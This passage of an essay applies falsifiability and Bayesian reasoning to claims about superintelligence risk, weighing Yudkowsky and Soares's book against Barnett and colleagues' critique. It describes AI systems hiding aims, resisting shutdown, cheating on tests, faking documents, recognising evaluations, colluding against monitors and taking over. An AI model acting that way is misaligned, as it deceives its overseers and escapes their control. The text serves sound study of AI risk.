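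In *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) proposes a test for such rescues. He argues that scientists rarely drop a theory because one fact contradicts it. They protect its "hard core", such as the law of gravitation, by changing a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. In a progressive research program, the theory leads to surprising new predictions, some of which come true. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 1758, and it did. In a degenerating program, the changes only accommodate known facts. Lakatos's example is Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. It happened in Russia instead, and Marxists explained this afterwards.

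By this test, Vulcan was as respectable a proposal as Neptune, because astronomers knew where to look for it. Adding that Vulcan was invisible would have been a mistake, because failing to see it would then no longer have counted against the proposal.

The same test applies to AI. Suppose a theory predicts that capable AIs will resist attempts to switch them off, and an experiment finds no resistance. A defender might say that the model behaved well because it recognized the experiment. If the defender adds that the model will resist when it sees no sign of an experiment, researchers can check that. But if the defender says only that models can always tell, no experiment could count against the theory. Sceptics can face the same test. When a model solves problems that they said no machine could solve, they may reply that it had memorized the answers. That is a good reply if they also predict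 that the model will fail on problems written after its training, and accept the result.

Lakatos's test is weak in that it sets no time limit. He says critics should treat young programs leniently, since some take decades to produce a successful prediction. He also says it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating program and try to improve it. Both sides in the argument about superintelligence can ask for that kind of patience.

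### Five ways to escape refutation

Claims about future AI escape refutation in five main ways, and each has a repair.

Some claims use undefined terms, such as "AI will get out of control". One listener might count it as confirmation when a program deletes a user's files against orders, while another might wait for machines to defy an army. Popper calls it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. Saying beforehand which event would count and who will judge would fix this.

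Some claims have no deadline, such as "Machines will take over all office work". Adding "within twenty years" is no better if the speaker says it again every year. The speaker should name a calendar date and keep the claim on record after that date passes.

A claim may also state only a probability. If someone gives a 20% chance that AI will end human control by 2050 and it doesn't, they can say they gave an 80% chance of that. No single outcome strictly refutes a probability between 0 and 1, but forecasters can give probabilities for many events so that others can score them. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred unrelated events and sixty of them happen, that is strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

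If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to confirm the prediction that it would, though survivors could refute that prediction if it included a deadline. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, as it must have for anyone to be here to check, so these failures are weaker evidence against the next one than a record of failed election forecasts would be. The speaker can make the claim easier to test by also predicting earlier steps that people would survive to observe, such as an AI that copies itself onto outside computers and defeats attempts to remove it.

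Finally, an auxiliary assumption may explain away every contrary observation. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion holds only "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include war, a legal ban and a lack of interest. The qualification is reasonable, since a world war could delay research. But if no explosion happens, a defender can nearly always find something to call a defeater, particularly a lack of interest. Defenders can fix this by listing the defeaters in advance and saying how large each must be. For example, they might count a war that halves the production of computer chips but not a bad year for investors.

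### Likelihood ratios

Falsification allows only two verdicts, refuted and not yet refuted. Most evidence about AI is too weak to refute anything but still worth something. Bayesian reasoning, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, lets us say how much. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is:

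odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose we give a claim a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. The result it predicts has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If the result appears, the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9, and the probability falls to about 1%.

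Popper's examples are special cases of this rule. An observation that a theory rules out has a ratio of 0, which refutes the theory at once. An observation that is equally probable whether the theory is true or false has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, which was the problem with Adler's thousand cases.

The rule also means that obedience and disobedience in the same test cannot both be evidence that an AI has dangerous aims. A common mistake is to count disobedience as evidence, then count obedience too because a cunning AI would obey. Suppose a dangerous AI would disobey in a given test with a probability of 30%, and a safe one with a probability of 10%. The ratio is then 3 for disobedience and 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, for obedience. Obedience must therefore lower the suspicion, though perhaps only slightly.

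Bayesian reasoning also helps with Duhem's problem of where to put the blame. Take the theory that capable AIs resist attempts to switch them off, and give it a probability of 90%. Give 60% to the separate assumption that today's models are capable enough to show this. If both are true, a certain test must find resistance, and otherwise it has an even chance of finding none. Suppose it finds none:

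1. The theory and the assumption are both true with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so at least one is false with a probability of 0.46.
2. Half of that, 0.23, is the probability of finding no resistance.
3. The theory is true, the assumption false and the test negative with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18.
4. So the theory now has a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.23, or 78%. The same method gives 13% for the assumption.

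It is reasonable here to put most of the blame on the assumption, but the theory loses some credibility too. Anyone who excuses the theory by saying that today's models are too weak to resist can hardly cite a model's resistance next month as proof of it.

Popper rejected probabilities for theories. He argued that even the best theory has a probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. His argument may hold for laws of nature, which apply everywhere and always, but it is hard to apply to a single event such as an AI winning a contest. People give odds on elections without this difficulty. A more serious problem with using probabilities is that somebody has to supply the numbers. Two people may disagree about how probable an observation would be if the claim were false, though they would at least know what they disagree about.

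### What quiet years tell us

Suppose we think an event has a 50% chance of happening within the next 50 years, and that if it does, every year is equally likely. Ten years pass without it. The probability of that was 40/50, or 0.8, if the event was going to happen within the 50 years, and 1 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.8 and the probability falls to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%. After 40 years without the event, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%.

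| Quiet years | Probability that the event will still happen by year 50 | Average chance in each remaining year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 44% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0% | none |

The probability falls slowly at first, so ten years without the event are a poor reason to ridicule someone who gave it fifty years. The last column shows that the chance for each remaining year rises, which may be surprising. As the years pass, we become less confident that the event will happen at all, but if it does, it has to happen within fewer years.

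A claim with no time limit may not become less probable as years pass without the event. Someone who says "some day" has not said how probable the event is in any particular year, and can insist that forty quiet years are as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 50% indefinitely. If they spread their 50% evenly over 10,000 years, forty quiet years would lower it only to 49.9%. Expecting an event late is honest, provided the person says so at the start and does not move the date afterwards.

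AI progress during the quiet years is also evidence. If the progress made in the first ten years were twice as probable with the event coming as without it, the odds would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the probability would rise to 62%. A decade without any progress would lower the probability to well below 44%.

### Teapots and dragons

People who think we should ignore untestable claims altogether often cite Bertrand Russell's teapot. In *Is There a God?* (1952), the philosopher imagines claiming that a china teapot, too small for the most powerful telescope to reveal, circles the sun between Earth and Mars (quoted on the site WIST). Nobody could disprove this, but if he went on to say that nobody may therefore doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. Humanists UK likewise says that it is futile to ask others to disprove the teapot, but that they should be able to doubt it.

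In another version, in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell says that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough "to be taken into account in practice". This is a separate argument, based on low probability. We think the teapot improbable because we know of no way it could have got there, and we would think so even if telescopes were good enough to look for it.

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1997) imagines telling a visitor that he has a dragon in his garage. The dragon is invisible, so the visitor proposes an infrared sensor to detect its fire, but the fire gives off no heat. Spray paint won't work because the dragon has no body for the paint to stick to. Sagan asks how this dragon differs from no dragon at all. He says claims that cannot be disproved are worthless as guides to the truth, though they may inspire us. According to *Sagan* (2007), a blog post about the chapter, he then asks what to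 think if many otherwise reasonable people reported such dragons.

Superintelligence differs from the teapot because we know how it might come about. Companies are building more and more capable AI systems, and tests can measure their progress as long as the tests are hard enough. Effort alone would not be enough to set superintelligence apart, since alchemists also worked to find the philosopher's stone, but without measurable progress. Popper points out that learned men kept searching for it because they believed in something like his Latin formula for almost 2,000 years.

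Sagan's question also has a different answer for AI. We can safely ignore a dragon that never affects anything, but an AI with hidden aims might behave like a harmless one for years and then act on those aims. The two AIs would therefore differ, even if we found out too late.

Still, some claims about AI resemble the dragon. Suppose someone says that a dangerous AI will behave perfectly until nobody can stop it. Researchers offer to watch it when it has no sign of a test, and the person replies that it will know anyway. They offer to search the network's numbers for traces of deceit, and the person replies that it will have disguised them. They offer to have a second AI watch the first, and the person replies that the two will conspire. Each reply might be true, and researchers could investigate each of them. But someone who gives all three in advance and names no other test that would change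 their mind is asking others to take their word for it, and Russell's point about the burden of proof applies fully to them.

### The faults of the sample claim

The contest with teams of experts has published rules, so it is the soundest part of the sample claim. The other parts need work:

| Words in the claim | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "One day" | No deadline | Name a year |
| "more work than people can check" | Undefined: ordinary computers already do more arithmetic than people can check | State the share of its work that people check |
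| "Some of its aims will conflict with theirs" | Undefined, and open to the excuse that an obedient AI is hiding its aims | Describe conduct instead of aims |
| "won't be able to correct it or switch it off" | No deadline: how long must they fail? | Set a period |
| "end human control of the future" | Undefined, and perhaps nobody would be left to record it | Choose an earlier sign that people could observe |

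The claim does not hide behind a probability, since it says "will". Its author may well retreat to "might" under questioning, and should then say how probable it is. With the repairs, the claim reads:

"By the end of 2076, an AI will win the contest against teams of ten leading experts. Within five years of winning, while people check less than a tenth of its work, it will keep doing something its operators have told it to stop. They will try to correct it or switch it off, and a year later they will still not have succeeded."

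The claim uses a year of failed attempts to switch the AI off as a proxy for the end of human control, which nobody could observe on a particular date. The claim is now false if no AI wins in time, if the winner stops when told to, or if its operators manage to switch it off within the year. It would also be false if people lost control because the AI was so useful that they never tried to switch it off, so refuting this version would not refute some related claims. Its author still has to say whether a worldwide ban on such AI would make the claim false or cancel it. If no AI ever wins the contest, nobody can prove the claim false before 2077, a long wait for anyone who has to make a decision now.

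## A worked dispute: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The best-known claim about superintelligence is no easier to test than the sample claim. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. The claim is falsifiable, because a single such superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. But testing it would require building one, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

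The book became a New York Times bestseller. Its endorsers include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the actor Mark Ruffalo, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), some of its harshest critics, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that its method is closer to theology than to science. They run Mechanize, a company that works to automate labor, and their essay begins by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the book being wrong. Yudkowsky has an interest in being right, since he has warned of this danger for about twenty years, but we can't tell whose arguments are better from either side's interests.

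### The argument in seven premises

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies on parables and never sets out its premises. The following list is based mainly on the summary by Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare:

1. Companies are trying to build a superintelligence, the laws of physics allow it, and sooner or later somebody will succeed.
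2. Engineers grow AIs instead of designing them, and nobody can read a trained AI's billions of numbers well enough to know what it will do.
3. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks makes it act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
4. What the AI ends up wanting will match its makers' intentions only in situations like those it met in training.
5. A superintelligence with such aims would have better uses for the Earth's resources than keeping people alive.
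6. If it came into conflict with people, it would win.
7. Engineers can try out their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough.

The book's title depends only on premises 2 to 7, because it says what happens *if* anyone builds it.

In the book's online supplement, under *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the title does not express complete certainty. They compare it to warning a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. But Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To get that figure from seven premises, one would need to be about 99.93% sure of each, given the ones before it. Small doubts add up quickly, so someone who gives each premise 90%, given the ones before it, should give all seven together 0.9<sup>7</sup>,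 or about 48%. The chance that everyone dies could be higher, since people might die in some other way if a premise failed.

*IABIED Book Review*, a forum post, sorts the book's critics by which step of its argument they reject. Some doubt that intelligence brings much power, or that superintelligence is possible. Others expect superintelligence soon but think alignment will be easy enough. The dispute with Barnett and colleagues is mostly about premises 4 and 7.

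### The analogy with evolution

In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain premise 4 with the example of an AI trained to paint your barn red. The AI may come to care about red barns, bright colors, smooth arm movements, your approving looks or, most likely, a mixture of many such things. All of these aims produce a red barn during training, so training doesn't select between them. They could lead to very different behavior once the AI is much smarter or can change its own surroundings.

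Their main evidence that this happens is human evolution, which favored people who left many descendants. Yet most people don't want as many children as possible, and men have never lined up in large numbers to donate to sperm banks. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for $1, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children. About 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, a million divided by our 46 chromosomes. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right figure is twice as high, which makes the refusals even more striking. They warn readers not to take the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't typical.

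Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is a poor model of how AIs learn. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual way of training an AI, adjusts every number in the network directly. They say it is more like the learning inside a brain, and that such learning is predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

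S.K., a forum user who answered the essay line by line, objects that people also break the rules they grew up with, such as those about sex outside marriage. Neither example is much evidence about AI, because human children start with inborn drives that no network has.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay makes a better objection, which is that developers do not set those billions of numbers one by one. They choose a scoring rule and a standard method of adjustment, both simple enough to fit into a genome, and then see what results. The commenter is right that adjusting every number does not solve the problem of the barn, because even precise adjustments still reward behavior, and several aims can produce the same behavior.

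But developers also choose the training data, so they can add cases in which the aims would lead to different actions, such as a barn that should be green or one that nobody is watching. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer to supervise it, pause it to check its progress and introduce clever tests. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of writing about kindness. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even if an AI has a good concept of goodness, nobody knows how to make it pursue that concept reliably.

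A separate argument is that an AI's abilities will improve while its aims go wrong. *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard compared to the second thing?*, an older forum exchange, includes the claim that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that fall down, but nothing similar happens to one that cares about the wrong things. Another participant objects that this is not always true. Trainers can correct wrong aims, but only while they can recognize them from what the AI does.

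Evolution is a single case, so it shows that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not how often this happens. Researchers can study how often it happens in today's models. They could train a model in settings where doing good work always pleases a supervisor, then test it where the two require different actions and see which it pursues. Yudkowsky and Soares say the relationship between what developers ask for and what an AI ends up wanting will not be simple or predictable. If researchers could regularly predict the results of such experiments, premise 4 would become less plausible. The theory therefore has implications for present systems, although the book makes little use of them.

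### Six exhibits

Barnett and colleagues do not ask for a murderous superintelligence as proof. They ask what the theory predicts about the AIs we already have, because a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". The nearest thing to an answer they found is a list in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement:

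- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that spreads by itself.
- In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user said that it apologized when caught, then cheated again where the cheating was harder to spot.
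- xAI's Grok talked like a Nazi and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions, sometimes to the point of psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect this if AIs have "alien drives" that usually happen to coincide with helpfulness, but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behavior is rare. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier also sees nothing alien in flattery, which keeps customers coming back.

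S.K. replies that Grok apparently became MechaHitler because a developer had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that hardly any ordinary person would respond to that instruction this way. The supplement also describes stranger cases that Barnett and colleagues do not discuss. In the video game Minecraft, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them.

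Premise 4 requires only that an AI's aims differ from the intended ones, so whether the behavior is alien matters less than either side suggests. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay says that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because that person would probably have selfish preferences. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines the possibility that an AI could have strange motives and still be safe enough to use.

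A different weakness of the list is that Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with a very weak rival, the view that making AIs nice is easy. The six cases are strong evidence against that view, but we would also expect a list like this if training mostly produced the behavior developers want, along with faults that they find and repair. What happened to Claude Opus 4 fits both this theory and theirs. Anthropic said the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market, but also that extreme actions, though rare, were more common than in its earlier models.

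### Predictions and afterthoughts

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining everything after the fact. They say the two foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make models this capable friendly, and then claimed their theory had always been compatible with both.

Collier supports part of this charge. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand, and he argued that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. The new book argues that AIs will have strange values because engineers grow them rather than write them by hand. The technology and the reason have changed, but the conclusion has not. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", meaning that facts about present AI count when they support it but not when they don't. A defender can say that different arguments may lead to the same true conclusion.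 But if the conclusion would be the same however engineers built AIs, the way they build them is not a strong reason to believe it.

In the book's favor, the computer scientist Aaronson says in a blog post, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs now do things Yudkowsky warned about decades ago, such as lying to people to reach a goal and tampering with how they are scored. A commenter on the forum copy replies that researchers had noticed the scoring problem before Yudkowsky wrote about AI. In a 1998 paper, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got rewards for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. The warning about scoring came true, but anyone who knew about the bicycle program could have given it without believing the rest of the theory.

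Yudkowsky has made at least one much riskier prediction. Collier recalls Yudkowsky's view that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and says they have spent plenty of time there. This counts against his picture of how AI progresses, but also against the charge that he never makes predictions that could fail.

### How much is friendly behavior worth?

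Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations their training never covered. Barnett and colleagues say we rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, though they think the theory most naturally predicts that we would. S.K. replies that no present AI could survive without people or defeat them, so it would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, the absence of plots is about as probable whether the theory is true or false, so it is weak evidence for either side.

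Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly conversation also reveals little about what drives a model, because developers train models until they sound friendly. An AI can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that acting nice 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice.

Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would make us suspect anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, we eat the cookies. They are right that a mere possibility is no reason for suspicion. But we trust the coworker partly because we have met many coworkers and almost none were poisoners, and nobody has that kind of experience with AIs that could carry out such a plot.

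Some invented numbers show how much we can learn from friendly behavior. Suppose an AI has a 10% probability of having hidden bad aims. If its aims are bad, it acts friendly 98% of the time, because it is pretending. If its aims are good, it acts friendly only 99% of the time, because it sometimes makes mistakes. The likelihood ratio for a friendly act is 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99, so one friendly act lowers the probability of bad aims from 10% to about 9.9%.

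If a hundred friendly acts in a row were independent, each would multiply the odds by about 0.99. Using the unrounded ratio, all hundred together would cut the odds to a little over a third of what they were, and the probability to 3.9%. A thousand would cut the probability to about one in 230,000. Barnett and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they point to the millions of daily conversations.

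The acts are not independent if the AI is pretending consistently. An AI that hides its aims in one conversation, because it has nothing to gain by revealing them, will probably hide them in the next for the same reason. In the extreme case, the first friendly act guarantees all the others, so a hundred of them provide no more evidence than one and the probability stays at 9.9%.

A better test can achieve much more. Suppose an AI with bad aims fails it 30% of the time, while one with good aims still fails only 1%.

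| What we observe | Likelihood ratio for bad aims | Probability of bad aims, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One friendly act | 0.99 | 9.9% |
| One unfriendly act | 2 | 18% |
| The AI passes the better test | 0.71 | 7.3% |
| The AI fails the better test | 30 | 77% |

Passing the test once lowers our suspicion as much as 34 independent friendly acts would. Yudkowsky and Soares can give good behavior less weight than bad, as in the earlier example of obedience and disobedience, but they have to give it some weight.

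The dispute is therefore about which tests can tell the two kinds of AI apart. The supplement recommends looking at edge cases, where an AI is under pressure or in unfamiliar surroundings. Barnett and colleagues reject one kind of edge case, the "jailbreak", in which someone feeds a model strange text to make it ignore its rules, because they see no reason to think anyone will choose inputs to trip up a superintelligence. This is a fair objection to using jailbreaks to predict ordinary behavior, but it doesn't apply to tests that offer a model a realistic chance to gain something by breaking the rules. S.K. points to a harder problem, which is that the best models can probably detect when someone is testing them. The 30% in the example would then shrink toward 1%, and the test would be no better than an ordinary conversation.

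### Do we get only one try?

People have made cars and planes safer by building them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. Premise 7 is Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for thinking this won't work with superintelligence. They distinguish between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us or resist correction, and "after", when it must never try either because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before, but the ideas have to work after. Space probes pose a similar problem, because many of their faults appear only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe.

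Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still correct mistakes. They add that language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. Kraus also finds that the book does not explain why the division would be sharp. Collier thinks premise 7 depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the introduction covers in two sentences. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on such a jump.

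He is partly right, because premise 7 combines two claims:

- There will be a first AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
- What engineers learn from weaker AIs will not be enough to stop it from trying.

If AIs ever become that powerful, one of them will be the first, however slowly they improve. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare slowly improving AIs to enslaved dragons that will roast their owners once fully grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. A commenter on another forum post, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, writes that moving continuously between two points "does not change the need to generalize across them".

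The claim about what engineers learn is much less certain. Another participant in the same discussion points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The differences between the two places don't affect the machine. Gaining the power to kill everyone would likewise not change how an AI with good aims behaves, but it would be decisive for an AI that had been hiding bad aims, because acting on them could now succeed. So premise 7 depends heavily on premise 4. If today's methods give AIs aims that only look good, the tests before the gap are misleading, but if the aims really are good, there may be little left to go wrong.

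A commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes a common view among critics that there is a first critical try, but people can learn from experiments beforehand. The question is then how much of that learning will carry over. Slow progress should help, because AIs would spend longer being strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to succeed. If some of them misjudge their chances, people will see failed attempts. There will be no warning only if every dangerous AI waits until it is sure of winning.

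Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, that warnings don't help people who don't know what to do about them. They give the example of OceanGate, whose submersible took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic until it imploded in 2023. But OceanGate could have stopped diving, so the example is a better argument for heeding warnings than for thinking them useless.

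*A Closer Look at Before and After* answers the charge that the argument is unscientific by saying that engineers sometimes have to get something right in conditions they cannot test beforehand, as the designers of space probes do. Those designers succeed because they have well-tested theories of gravity, heat and radiation, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers have nothing comparable. This is a strong reason to doubt anyone who guarantees success, but a weaker reason to predict certain failure, which also takes a theory, though perhaps a simpler one. We can safely bet against a probe built by people who know no physics because most ways of building a probe fail. Premise 4 concerns whether most ways of training an AI fail too.

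### Would people lose?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Their book includes a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes, for example by guarding the AI more closely, securing the laboratories and having cheaper AIs read everything it writes. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI even after years of plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that already has AIs nearly as capable as Sable.

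Kraus's most important reason for hope is that AIs could help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to find the solution would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to be useful and still safe enough to use. Researchers can find out gradually whether such an AI exists by giving AIs alignment problems whose answers people can check. Billions of other AIs might also resist a rogue one, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to side with each other instead.

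### The incidents of 2026

The book and the essay appeared in 2025. In 2026, agents run by AI companies acted outside the limits their developers had set, and some broke into other organizations' computers during tests. METR investigated one of these attacks and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

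If premise 4 is true, we should expect something like this. The agents' developers wanted an honest measurement, but the agents pursued good treatment from the scorer, which usually goes along with good work. But this also fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who had named "reward hacking", the pursuit of a high score by unintended means, as one of the most plausible risks of future AI. An interest in the scorer is not especially alien either, since students also want to know how their teachers mark exams.

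The scale of the incidents counts more against Barnett and colleagues, who argued that models were becoming much more controllable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that incidents this serious had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a 40% chance if training leaves faults that developers can repair, and a 5% chance if making AIs nice is easy. The incidents then favor the book's theory by 12 to 1 over the theory that niceness is easy, but by only 1.5 to 1 over the theory of repairable faults. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 raises a probability from 10% to about 14%.

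The attack that METR investigated deserves less weight for two reasons. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so breaking into computers was close to what the testers had asked for. They were also trying to understand a scoring system, which is very different from trying to remove human control. Still, the incidents support the critics' expectation of a middle stage, in which AIs misbehave seriously and people survive to study it. They also show that not every AI waits until it is sure of winning.

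How agents behave after the repairs should tell us more. If Barnett and colleagues are right, agents should break their limits less often as developers learn from each case, even in situations the developers did not foresee. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, each repair should work in situations like the one that prompted it but fail in new ones, especially where an agent has more to gain.

### Which premises can anyone test?

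| Premise | What researchers can test now | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody will build it | How fast abilities are growing | Whether growth continues that far; without a date, nothing refutes the premise |
| 2. Nobody can read an AI's numbers well enough | Whether researchers can predict a model's behavior from its numbers | Whether their methods keep up with larger models |
| 3. Training for success produces wants | Whether agents keep pursuing a goal around obstacles | Little |
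| 4. The wants will be the wrong ones | Which aim a model follows when two come apart | Whether the results hold for much more capable AIs |
| 5. Its aims leave no room for people | Whether agents take resources they don't need for a task | Whether a superintelligence would do so at our expense |
| 6. It would win | How well guards, monitors and laboratories stop today's AIs | The full contest, which nobody can safely hold |
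| 7. Lessons from weak AIs will not be enough | Whether safety methods from one generation work on the next | The step to the first AI that could kill everyone |

The charge of unfalsifiability is fair for the full versions of premises 5, 6 and 7, at least if we want to test them while the answer can still help us. It is wrong for premises 2 and 3, which ordinary research can test, and only half right for premise 4. Most of the book's case depends on premise 4. Experiments on present models can make that premise more or less probable but cannot settle it, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, a new kind of AI might make everything we learn from today's models irrelevant. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to their own six exhibits.

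Neither side has said clearly enough what would change its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares could name the experimental results that would make them give up premise 4. Barnett and colleagues could say how many serious incidents, after how many attempted repairs, would persuade them that fixing faults one at a time is not working.

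## Turning a scenario into forecasts that can fail

Nobody can score a story about the future as a whole, but people can score the separate predictions in it. Take the story of Sable, the AI that steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Turning such a scenario into forecasts takes six steps:

1. Break the story into events that people could observe. Sable, for example, has to copy itself before it can do much else.
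2. Give each event a calendar date.
3. Say who will decide whether it has happened, and on what evidence.
4. Look for early events on which believers and sceptics disagree. If both sides expect AI to write most software by 2028, they will learn nothing about who is right when it does.
5. Have both sides write down a probability for each event.
6. Score them when the date arrives.

People most often skip step 3. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* grades various people's forecasts for that year. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The post rates this as mostly false, but adds that the uneven abilities of AI make it hard to judge. Aidan McLau's forecast was also wrong, but its meaning was clear. He had given a 60% chance that a particular series of AI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems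 in mathematics.

Step 5 helps even before any results are in. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. Once the numbers are written down, people can at least say whether they are more or less worried than someone else, and why.

### Ten steps at 90% each

Small doubts add up in any scenario, as they did in the seven premises of Yudkowsky and Soares. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, the chance of the whole chain is:

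0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35, or 35%

If a scenario has ten steps and each is 95% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 60% chance of happening. At 80% a step, the chance is only 11%. Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, though it often makes it more convincing. Details also make a story easier to check. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, discusses this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but working out a specific story is useful even if that story is unlikely.

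The 35% is the chance of one chain, and the chance of its ending can be higher because other chains can lead to the same ending. If three independent chains each had a 35% chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.65<sup>3</sup>, or 73%. Real chains usually share some steps, such as somebody building a very capable AI. The more they share, the closer the combined chance is to 35%.

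People on both sides of the argument about AI use this kind of multiplication. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project in which sceptics and worried experts debated for eight weeks. The sceptics said that human extinction would take many steps, several of them improbable. Some of the worried experts said that *survival* would take many steps. If ten safeguards must all hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding given that the others have held so far, the probability of survival is only 35%. Both sides use the same arithmetic but disagree about what happens when a step fails, and multiplying probabilities can't resolve that disagreement.

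### A score for two forecasters

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, subtract the forecast probability, square the result, and take the average over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so lower is better. Here are two imaginary forecasters on three invented questions:

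| Question | Believer | Sceptic | Outcome | Believer's squared error | Sceptic's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins a national programming contest | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
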